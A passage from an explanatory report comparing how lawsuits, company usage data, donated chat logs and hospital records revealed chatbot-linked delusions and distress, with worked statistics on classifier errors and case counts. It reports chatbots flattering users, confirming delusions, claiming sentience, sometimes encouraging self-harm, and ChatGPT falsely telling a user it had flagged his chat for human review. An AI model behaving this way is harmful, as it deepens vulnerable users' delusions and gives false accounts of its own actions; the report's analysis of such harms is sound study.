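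Relatives also have to find the chats. The Raines had access to their son's account, and a final video made Habib's father suspicious. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that he found the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. If a user deletes the conversations or nobody can unlock the phone, the family may never suspect the chatbot.

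Lawyers write complaints to persuade, and their descriptions are a poor substitute for a case definition. The petition to coordinate the first eight cases lists "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms in all of them, including Adam Raine's, although the published excerpts of his chats concern suicide. The petition also gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another, so even simple facts taken from it need checking. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the firms involved, announced two further suits in October over "AI-induced psychosis". The firm blames "predatory manipulation" in its press release, which does not mention a psychiatrist's diagnosis.

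The way lawyers group cases can also create patterns. All eight complaints in the petition blame GPT-4o for harms that arose in or after April 2025, the month of its faulty update. This is weaker evidence against the update than it looks. California courts coordinate cases that share common questions, so the lawyers had good reason to bring cases about the same version of the product. GPT-4o was also ChatGPT's default model for most of the period. Mathias Habib died about eight months after GPT-5 replaced it, so if his father's allegations are correct, the danger did not end with GPT-4o.

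Much of the evidence remains confidential even after somebody sues. OpenAI filed Adam Raine's transcripts under seal, saying that the complaint had quoted them selectively and that it wanted to limit the sensitive material it made public. In a December update, OpenAI (2025) said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The family thus wanted more disclosure than the company had provided, although privacy is a real concern. Because Garcia's case settled, no jury will judge its evidence.

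People are least likely to sue over harms that are small for each victim or that victims cannot see. An applicant wrongly rejected by a lending algorithm may lose a few hundred dollars and never learn why. Attorneys general can partly fill this gap because they can sue or investigate on behalf of the public. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over claims that its lending models disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that it had failed to test the models for this. The October suits against OpenAI likewise include claims about poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking, for which few individuals would hire a lawyer. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that advocacy groups tried to go further in November by suing five AI companies to stop them from developing new models.

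Deepfake victims often know about the harm but can't identify who made the image. A count of lawsuits would therefore miss many of them, though for a different reason than it would miss rejected borrowers.

Lawsuits can reveal harms that nobody was monitoring. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed the schedule she used to reduce her anti-seizure medication before she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a North Carolina couple who blame Gemini, used on a school-issued laptop, for their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plan. A search for psychosis would miss both cases, and a doctor treating seizures might not think to ask about a chatbot. Either case would justify a search for others like it.

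### What happened in drug litigation

Lawsuits over rofecoxib, the painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004, exposed an internal company analysis from April 2001. The analysis covered two trials of people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems, in which 34 people had died on the drug and 12 on placebo, in groups of nearly equal size. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who had worked as experts for plaintiffs, published the findings in *JAMA* in 2008 and argued that Merck had not given the analysis to the FDA promptly. Merck disputed their account. The documents came out more than three years after the drug left the market, too late to protect anyone taking it, but regulators could learn from them what to ask for the next time a company had worrying results.

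Lawsuits have also added reports to the databases that regulators use to find new side effects. Drug makers have to tell the FDA about serious reactions they learn of, including those alleged in lawsuits, so a law firm that recruits thousands of clients can generate thousands of reports. Lawyers and their clients can also send in reports directly. Michael Goodman and James Nordin reported in *Pediatrics* in 2006 that litigation accounted for most of the reports about thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, and many of those about autism in the vaccine database VAERS. Large studies have found no link between thimerosal and autism, but an analyst who looked only at the number of reports could have thought there was a growing problem.

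A reporting system for chatbots would be vulnerable to the same effect, especially while most of the lawsuits target one company. Suppose that such a system holds 1,000 reports about chatbot A and 3,000 about its competitors, and that 2% of each group mention delusions. The proportional reporting ratio is 1, so A does not stand out. If lawyers suing A's maker then submit 80 more reports of delusions, the ratio becomes

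$$\frac{100/1{,}080}{60/3{,}000} \approx 4.6$$

and A looks much worse than its competitors, although the chatbots are no more or less dangerous than before.

The FDA's drug database has a separate code for reports from lawyers, so analysts can repeat a calculation without those reports. Excluding them permanently would be a mistake, because a family like the Habibs may turn to a lawyer before speaking to a psychiatrist. Reports from chatbot lawsuits could be unusually informative if they came with complete, dated transcripts, because a reviewer could then check both the allegation and the company's answer.

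## Usage data held by AI companies, and chat logs donated by users

AI companies already hold the dated transcripts that a reviewer would want. Engineers use "telemetry" to mean data that a company gathers from the use of its own product. It covers people who never sue, see a psychiatrist or talk to a reporter. The company also knows roughly how many people used the product in a given week, which provides a denominator for estimating rates. Apart from documents that surface in court, outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish. A few users have given their chat logs to researchers, who can study far fewer people this way but in much more detail.

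### How a company counts conversations

ChatGPT's users send billions of messages a week, far too many for people to read. To count signs of psychosis, a company would typically do the following:

1. Staff write a definition of what they are looking for. OpenAI calls its definitions "taxonomies". They work like case definitions, but for text instead of patients.
2. An automated classifier, often a language model with the definition in its instructions, reads each message or conversation and gives it a label or a score.
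3. To save money, the company may run the classifier on a random sample.
4. People read some of the conversations without seeing the classifier's labels and check how often they agree with it.
5. Analysts divide the number of flagged users, conversations or messages by the total they examined.

Sampling adds little error at this scale. If 0.07% of users show some sign of psychosis, a random sample of a million users will contain about 700 of them, and chance will typically change that number by about 26, or less than 4%.

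The human checks are more difficult. Reading private chats is intrusive and slow, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. Experts also disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular replies to distressed users were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random yes-or-no answers.

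### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted them into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users:

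| | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, because one person can show more than one kind of sign, so they can't be added together.

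OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change, and that later figures may not be comparable with these. Platformer hoped for new data within six months or a year, but OpenAI does not appear to have published an updated estimate by December 2026.

The 0.07% figure covers a single week. The total for a year could range from 560,000 people, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if different people showed them each week.

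OpenAI's figure of 0.07%, or 70 people per 100,000, measures something different from NIMH's estimate that 15 to 100 people per 100,000 develop psychosis each year. NIMH counts people who become ill for the first time, while OpenAI counts everybody with possible signs, including people who have been ill for decades and people with mania but no psychosis.

An average over all users can also hide a much higher risk for some of them. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), mental health professionals said that OpenAI may be understating the danger, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. If all the flagged users are prone to delusional thinking, and 5% to 15% of ChatGPT's users are too, then between 0.5% and 1.4% of these vulnerable users are flagged in a given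 week.

### When most of the flags are wrong

A classifier can be right about nearly everybody and still produce a misleading count when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania. An invented classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, the results would be:

| | Signs present | Signs absent | Total |
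|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 560 | 999 | 1,559 |
| Not flagged | 140 | 998,301 | 998,441 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.16% of users, more than twice the true rate, and only 560 of its 1,559 flags (36%) are correct. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

If the company knows both error rates, it can correct the count. With a flagged share $f$, a share $s$ of real cases caught and a share $e$ of other users wrongly flagged, the true rate is

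$$p = \frac{f - e}{s - e}$$

OpenAI did not report either error rate with its figures or say whether it had made this correction. If 0.07% is the uncorrected share of flagged users and the classifier catches 80% of cases, the true rate would be about 0.075% with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but 0.025% with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The estimates differ threefold even though both classifiers would be right about more than 99.9% of healthy users.

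To measure $e$ and $s$, people have to read both flagged and unflagged conversations. In the invented example, the 140 missed cases are among 998,441 unflagged users. A reviewer would have to check about 7,100 users' chats, on average, to find one missed case, so a company can easily learn how many of its flags are wrong but will struggle to learn how many cases it misses.

False positives also accumulate with use. ChatGPT users sent an average of about 26 messages a week in July 2025. A classifier that wrongly flags one message in 26,000 will flag about 0.1% of people who send 26 messages a week, but about 1% of those who send 260. Heavy users would then appear to have worse mental health than light users even if there were no difference.

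Real improvements are also hard to detect. If the true rate in the example halved, from 0.07% to 0.035%, the share of users flagged would fall by only 18%, because most of the original flags were wrong.

### Why these figures cannot show cause

Even a perfect classifier would only count people who show signs of psychosis while using ChatGPT, including those who would have become ill anyway. To work out what ChatGPT contributed, investigators need to know how often the same signs would appear without it.

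According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the 0.07% came from a sample of conversations that OpenAI analysed after it released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI published no matching figure for the months when GPT-4o was the default model and many of the known cases began, so there is no earlier baseline for comparison. OpenAI did report that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired responses to mental health conversations by an estimated 65%, but this figure concerns the chatbot's replies and does not show whether fewer users became deluded.

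AI companies can make a better comparison with an A/B test, in which some users get a new version of a product while others keep the old one. If the company assigns users at random, this is a randomised experiment, and it can use a classifier to count signs of distress in both groups. The classifier will make mistakes in both, but the errors largely cancel out when the company compares the groups.

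The groups would need to be large. Suppose a new version doubles the true rate of psychotic signs from 0.07% to 0.14%. With a million users in each group, the invented classifier would flag about 1,560 people on the old version and 2,120 on the new one, an obvious difference. With 10,000 in each group, it would flag about 16 and 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A test that lasts a few days would also miss delusions that take weeks to develop.

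OpenAI ran an A/B test in April 2025, before it released the most notorious update to GPT-4o, but it used the test to find out whether people liked the new version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's first warning came in March 2025, when Sam Altman, its chief executive, and other leaders received a surge of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The company was then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

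OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several measures. For an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

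Most of the measures that OpenAI checked before release looked good:

- In automated tests of skills and behaviour, the model generally did well.
- In the A/B test, users seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred the responses of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.
- The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health, but it had no test for sycophancy among those it ran before a release.

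The warning signs came from people who had talked to the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. A member of Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, told the *Times* that HH seemed too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, and the team opened a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

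A test for sycophancy would not have been hard to build, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Steven Adler, who formerly led product safety at OpenAI, estimates that checking for sycophancy costs less than $10 in computing power.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

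The withdrawal came five days after release, compared with ten and a half months for RotaShield. But users found the fault, and OpenAI's product measures had been misleading. The chatbot was also annoying in a way that anyone could recognise and share, whereas a user who is pleased to be told he is a prophet won't complain about it.

The rollback also did not remove the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, to keep improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Allan Brooks's delusion came in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the later version, HH.

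OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat problems with a model's personality as reasons to block a release, to give more weight to testers' impressions and to announce even small updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some new versions early. These measures might catch another version like HH before release. To detect harm that develops slowly after release, the company would also need to follow users over time. By November 2025, it had begun searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

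### Clio and a study of Claude conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a system called Clio for studying conversations without showing them to its staff. Language models classify and summarise individual chats, software groups similar summaries, and another model describes each group without quoting anyone at length. Researchers read these descriptions.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Who's in Charge?* to look for disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They define disempowerment as a conversation leading someone to hold false beliefs about reality, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. The first, which they call reality distortion, is the closest to chatbot-linked psychosis.

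A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment. It rated a conversation as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusional belief in a government plot. The team used the word "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user ended up believing.

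Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of the 1.5 million Claude conversations, or about 1,100. In 0.048%, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. Some of these users had sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. The 0.048% figure is probably too low, because people can act on a delusion without telling Claude.

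Anthropic's 0.076% looks like confirmation of OpenAI's 0.07%, but the two companies measured different things:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Users active in a week | Conversations |
| What the classifier looked for | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in the user | Replies that could severely distort the user's view of reality |
| Includes people who were already ill | Yes | Yes, if Claude reinforced their beliefs |
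| Includes healthy people given false information | No, unless wrongly flagged | Yes |

Counting users instead of conversations could by itself change the result considerably. If a typical user had ten conversations a week, and each severe conversation involved a different user, 0.76% of users would be affected each week.

Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one severity level of people's ratings. This is a weak test because the scale has only four levels. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", and the severe cases are the ones that matter here. The small model also missed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe. It also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the results may leave out someone who planned to attack an imagined persecutor.

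The descriptions of the groups are more informative than the rates. In one group, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were stalking the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it accepted users' claims to be prophets or gods. Claude rarely invented a false story. More often, the user proposed an idea, asked for confirmation and built on Claude's confirmation, which resembles the UCSF team's account of Ms. A's chats.

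Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not study a year of them. They instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the company keeps for longer. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the rise to the new models, because it was gradual and the kind of person who rates conversations may also have changed.

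Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. OpenAI's error in April 2025 therefore looks like one that other companies could make too. A company that uses ratings to find harm will tend to count these conversations as successes.

Privacy rules limited the team to examining one conversation at a time, so it could not see whether a user who asked about a strange coincidence believed in a conspiracy a few days later.

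### Nineteen people's chat logs

Donated logs can show that kind of change because they often cover months. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore of Stanford University and colleagues collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person. Some people responded to a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project. Relatives supplied some of the logs. One user had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

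The researchers read parts of the logs and drew up 28 codes, or labels for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three previous messages as context.

In a check of 560 examples, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Two researchers also read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal messages but only 82 of the 133 for violent ones, so 38% of the flags for violence were wrong. The people in this study were in serious trouble, and violent thoughts were far more common among them than among ordinary users, so the model would probably do much worse on a random sample of chats.

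The users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. In 21.2% of their messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient, and in 37.5% they gave the user or the user's ideas grand importance. The paper reports sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures include replies that merely summarise what the user said, which a good therapist also does.

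When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The results for violence are less clear. The chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in 17% of cases according to the paper's text, but in one-third of cases according to a chart in the same paper.

Conversations typically went on more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest. Romantic talk may have kept people chatting, but people who were going to chat for a long time anyway may also have been more likely to turn romantic.

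The logs contain behaviour that a study of single conversations would miss. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept refining it. Each chat might look like odd fiction, but together they show a user trying to keep a companion alive. Another user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

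All 19 logs show delusional thinking because the researchers excluded those that did not. The researchers also received logs only from users or relatives who knew about the collection and were willing to share the chats. Such a sample can't be used to calculate rates for chatbot users in general. It also can't be used to determine which chatbot behaviors were harmful, because it includes no comparison group of people who sent 20,000 messages and stayed well. Moore and colleagues warn that their codes describe these users and can't be used to distinguish delusional conversations from others.

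Donated logs did not provide an early warning either. Most of the chats in which the researchers could identify the model were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the default seven months before the paper came out in March 2026. But the team has published its codes and software, so an AI company could run the same analysis on heavy users who did not become ill.

### The dispute over disclosure

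Adler criticised OpenAI in *The New York Times* the day after the company published its October figures. He called them a small step and argued that OpenAI should publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other safety problems. In *Moral hazard*, DT Next's edited version of the article, he objected that OpenAI left out the historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved.

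Adler also warns, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, that companies prefer to publish material that makes them look good. For example, the subtitle of OpenAI's October announcement gives the reduction in undesired responses, not the number of people in distress. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to play down the problem. That month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

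Anthropic's study is a counterexample, because the company published evidence that a problem had grown over a year and that its customers liked the conversations involved. It also released its classifier prompts so that competitors could make the same measurements. But Anthropic chose the subject and the timing, and one good paper does not replace regular figures that a company must publish even when they are unfavorable.

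The companies' own publications give privacy as one reason for caution about releasing data. People tell chatbots things they would not tell their families, and even a transcript without names can identify someone. This is a strong argument against releasing conversations, but it is weak when applied to aggregate figures such as percentages. As a compromise, Moore and colleagues suggest that companies share anonymised data on harms, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories.

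The measurements are also hard to make, and they keep changing. If OpenAI improved the hypothetical classifier so that it wrongly flagged 0.05% of healthy users instead of 0.1%, the share of users flagged would fall by about a third although nobody's health had improved. A journalist comparing two quarterly reports could mistake this for progress, or mistake a more sensitive classifier for a growing crisis. But the company could run the old and new classifiers on the same sample and publish both results with their error rates. Changing methods are therefore a reason to publish more detail rather than nothing, though this doesn't settle whether the law should require such reports.

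The delay before publication may have been longer for some harms than for others. In August 2025, when users were mourning the loss of GPT-4o, Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models was something OpenAI had "been closely tracking for the past year or so", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*. If so, OpenAI began tracking attachment by about August 2024 and published an estimate of how common it was roughly 14 months later.

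OpenAI mentioned emotional reliance in its August 2024 report on GPT-4o. In March 2025 it published *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But outsiders had no figure for how many users were affected. The Reddit alert that Dai and colleagues say was possible in October 2024 would have given them only a trend in posts.

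Altman's post is weaker evidence that OpenAI had been tracking delusions for a year. The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks* quotes him as saying that the company does not want its AI to reinforce delusions in fragile users, but Storyboard18's *AI dangers* describes attachment as what the company had tracked. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the *Times* that the emails of March 2025 alerted the company to the new behaviour. By his account, the first warning about delusions came about seven months before the first published estimate. For at least part of that time, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it had no estimate to withhold.

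According to the Raine family, OpenAI's software was already labelling individual messages as self-harm content. A duty to publish would have made OpenAI disclose whatever it knew about attachment sooner, but the company would have had to assign someone to count cases of delusions and suicidal thoughts before it could report on them.

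## How early and how completely each source saw the same harm

By the end of April 2025, at least five sources had evidence of a possible link between chatbots and delusions. Vanderbilt had at least four cases in its hospital records, and the FTC had three complaints. The Human Line Project was receiving its first questionnaires. Strangers had been writing to OpenAI's executives about revelations from ChatGPT, and a growing share of Reddit posts described relying on it for emotional support. Nobody had access to all of this evidence. *Rolling Stone* published the first article on the subject a few days later.

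### One timeline with three dates

The measured delay depends heavily on the starting date. The data may exist long before anyone could reasonably detect a signal in it, and more time may pass before the public hears of that signal.

| Evidence | Data existed | A signal was possible | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Østergaard's hypothesis | No cases yet | Not applicable | August 2023 |
| Vanderbilt's records | From December 2022 | About May 2024 (four cases) | June 2026 (preprint), October 7, 2026 (journal) |
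| Trend in r/ChatGPT posts | From December 2022 | October to December 2024, for emotional reliance only | June 2026 |
| Emails to OpenAI's executives | March 2025 | March 2025 | November 2025 |
| Complaints to the FTC | From March 2025 | End of April 2025 (three complaints) | August 2025 |
| Human Line questionnaires | About April 2025 | About April 2025 | By November 2025 |
| Relatives' accounts to reporters | From about 2023 | Spring 2025 | Early May 2025 |
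| Central Denmark's records | From September 2022 | June 2025 at the latest | November 2025 (preprint) |
| UCSF case report | Probably from May 2025 | One case is rarely enough | Late 2025 |
| ChatGPT conversations | From November 2022 | Unknown, because OpenAI did not look for distress until later | October 27, 2025 |
| Lawsuits over delusions | From spring 2025 | November 2025 | November 6, 2025 |
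| Donated chat logs | Collected from September 2025 | Early 2026 | March 2026 |

The dates in the "signal" column are optimistic because they assume that someone was already looking for the harm. In May 2024, an analyst at Vanderbilt would have had to search psychotic patients' notes for mentions of chatbots when hardly anyone suspected a connection.

Even so, Vanderbilt probably had the earliest pattern, and its study was among the last to appear. About 25 months passed between the fourth case and the preprint. Most of that delay came before anybody searched, and only two months came after the researchers had finished collecting data, so faster journals would have saved little time. Journals can also be quick. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, Østergaard (2025) moved from what he called guesswork to emerging cases, and the journal accepted his editorial two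 days after receiving it. The journal that published the report by Pierre and colleagues released it ahead of the printed issue because the subject was timely.

OpenAI, which was able to act, says it learned of the problem in March 2025. That was about ten months after Vanderbilt's first four cases. The delay was closer to two years if Kat's husband, whose story *Rolling Stone* told, was among the first to be harmed.

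Some people at OpenAI had worried about vulnerable users much earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how the company's language model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Outside developers were already using the model in Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, and some Replika users had become dependent on their companions. Krueger told the *Times* that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But her concern was dependence and suicide, so it doesn't count as an early warning about delusions.

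A report can also reach the right company and go no further. After Allan Brooks, the Ontario man who later sued OpenAI, realised that ChatGPT had misled him for weeks, he asked it to report the conversation. It said it had flagged the chat for human review, which it could not do. He wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered his transcripts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recounts in an article excerpted in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) that a member of staff replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. After Brooks protested, he received a generic message about chatbots' mistakes. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Apparently nobody at the company connected those flags with Brooks's report and his offer of the full transcript.

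OpenAI could respond to automated flags when it was watching for a change in them. Dai and colleagues note that in June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, because the rate of content flags had risen. They believe this was the company's first withdrawal of that kind.

### What each source can count

Early evidence is of limited use if it covers only a small, unusual group of cases. The sources differ as much in completeness as in speed:

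| Source | Where most time is lost | Denominator | Who is missed | What inflates the count | Nearest medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' reports | Connecting the illness to a chatbot, then writing it up | None, or the clinicians surveyed | People who never seek care, patients nobody asks | Publicity, vague survey questions, duplicates | Case reports and Yellow Cards |
| Record searches | Before anybody decides to search | Patients, but not chatbot users | Patients whose notes omit their chatbot use | Staff asking more often | Vaccine Safety Datalink, without the vaccination record |
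| Journalists, support groups and incident databases | Before a family contacts somebody | None | People with private or unremarkable stories | Viral stories, one person in several files | McBride's letter about thalidomide |
| Posts and complaints | Reading and combining them | Posts on the forum, none for complaints | People who still trust the chatbot | Fashionable topics, campaigns | Patients' reports to VAERS |
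| Lawsuits | Preparing the case, then waiting for discovery | None | People with small losses or no access to the chats | Law firms' recruitment | Company documents from the rofecoxib suits |
| Company telemetry | Deciding to look, then to publish | Users or conversations | People who don't type their symptoms | False positives | A manufacturer's internal safety file |
| Donated logs | Recruiting donors | None | Users who don't volunteer | Selection of severe cases | Medical charts that investigators request after a report |

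Telemetry is the only source that counts possible cases and exposure in the same population, but it contains no diagnoses. Hospitals have diagnoses but rarely know who uses a chatbot. A good estimate of risk therefore probably requires linking telemetry to hospital records for the same people, as UCSF and Stanford plan to do on a small scale.

Publicity can inflate almost every count in the table. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025) reported in August that accounts of people losing touch with reality had gone viral in recent weeks. That publicity could have increased the number of reports reaching psychiatrists, reporters and lawyers alike that month. Among Reddit posts containing the words "bot" or "chatbot", Dai and colleagues found that the share discussing the psychological effects of chatbots on people rose from 1%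 in January 2023 to 24% in November 2025. A count of such posts would have measured concern about the harm as well as the harm itself. Publicity can affect even telemetry, since users who have read about AI psychosis may test a chatbot with invented delusions.

### Why 0.07% in a week and 0.013% in 40 months can both be right

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Vanderbilt found chatbot-linked psychosis in 0.013% of its mental health patients over about 40 months. The hospital's figure looks far too low, because psychiatric patients should be at higher risk than the average user and the hospital's count covered a much longer period.

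The percentages measure different things. OpenAI's includes anyone whose messages suggest psychosis or mania, even if the person has been ill for decades and the chatbot answered sensibly. Vanderbilt's includes only psychotic patients whose chatbot use was recorded by a clinician and whose psychosis the raters linked to that use.

An invented calculation shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose that Vanderbilt's 215,712 patients showed signs in their chats exactly as often as OpenAI's users:

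| Step | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in one week | 0.07% of patients | 151 |
| Really psychotic | 36% of those flagged | 54 |
| Psychosis linked to the chatbot | One in four | 14 |
| Recorded in the notes | One in ten | 1.4 |
| Total over 40 months | A new group every two months, so 20 groups | 27 |

The result is close to Vanderbilt's 28, but other reasonable assumptions would give 3 or 300. The two published figures are compatible mainly because they constrain each other so little. They would conflict if Vanderbilt had asked every patient about chatbots, read all their chats and still found only 28 cases. Most of the people OpenAI flagged would then probably be false positives or people whose illness had nothing to do with the chatbot.

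The time window matters too. OpenAI's weekly share of 0.07% could become anywhere from 0.07% to about 12% over 40 months, depending on how many of the same users show signs again each week. Becker's Behavioral Health mistakenly gave OpenAI's figure as the share "in a given month", which could understate the monthly share fourfold, since that could be anywhere from 0.07% to about 0.3%.

### Estimating the cases on no list

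No source records every case, but the overlap between two lists can give a rough estimate of how many cases are on neither. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark and release some animals, then count the marked ones in a second catch. *Capture-recapture methods in epidemiology* describes how health researchers use it to correct for missed cases.

Suppose a hospital has a list of 50 people with chatbot-linked psychosis, a support group in the same city has a list of 40, and 5 people are on both. The hospital has therefore found 5 of the support group's 40 people, or one in eight. If those 40 are typical of all cases, the hospital has found one in eight of the whole, and the total is eight times 50, or 400. In general, for lists of $M$ and $n$ people with $m$ on both, the estimate is

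$$\hat N = \frac{nM}{m} = \frac{40 \times 50}{5} = 400$$

*On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling* calls this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. The two lists contain 85 different people, so 315 would be missing from both.

With so few matches, a small change in their number changes the estimate a lot. Four people on both lists would give 500, and six would give 333. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, had the same problem because some of its counts had fewer than ten children in common.

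*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* gives four conditions for using two lists. The population must not change between the counts, researchers must recognise everybody who appears twice, each person must have the same chance of being found, and being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other. Chatbot cases would violate all four to some extent, and shared publicity is probably the worst problem.

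Suppose there really are 400 cases, and 100 of these people have families who read about AI psychosis in the news. Those families tell the doctor about the chatbot and contact the support group. The hospital then identifies 40 of the 100, and the group identifies 30. If the lists are otherwise independent within this group, about 12 people will be on both. Among the other 300 people, each list finds only 10, and they have almost nobody in common. The lists still have 50 and 40 names, but about 12 now overlap, so the estimate becomes

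$$\frac{40 \times 50}{12.3} \approx 162$$

which is less than half the true number. The extra matches make the lists look more complete than they are, while the 300 people whose families missed the news hardly affect the overlap. Direct referrals have the same effect. If the support group sends its members to a reporter, the reporter's list will overlap heavily with the group's, however many other cases exist.

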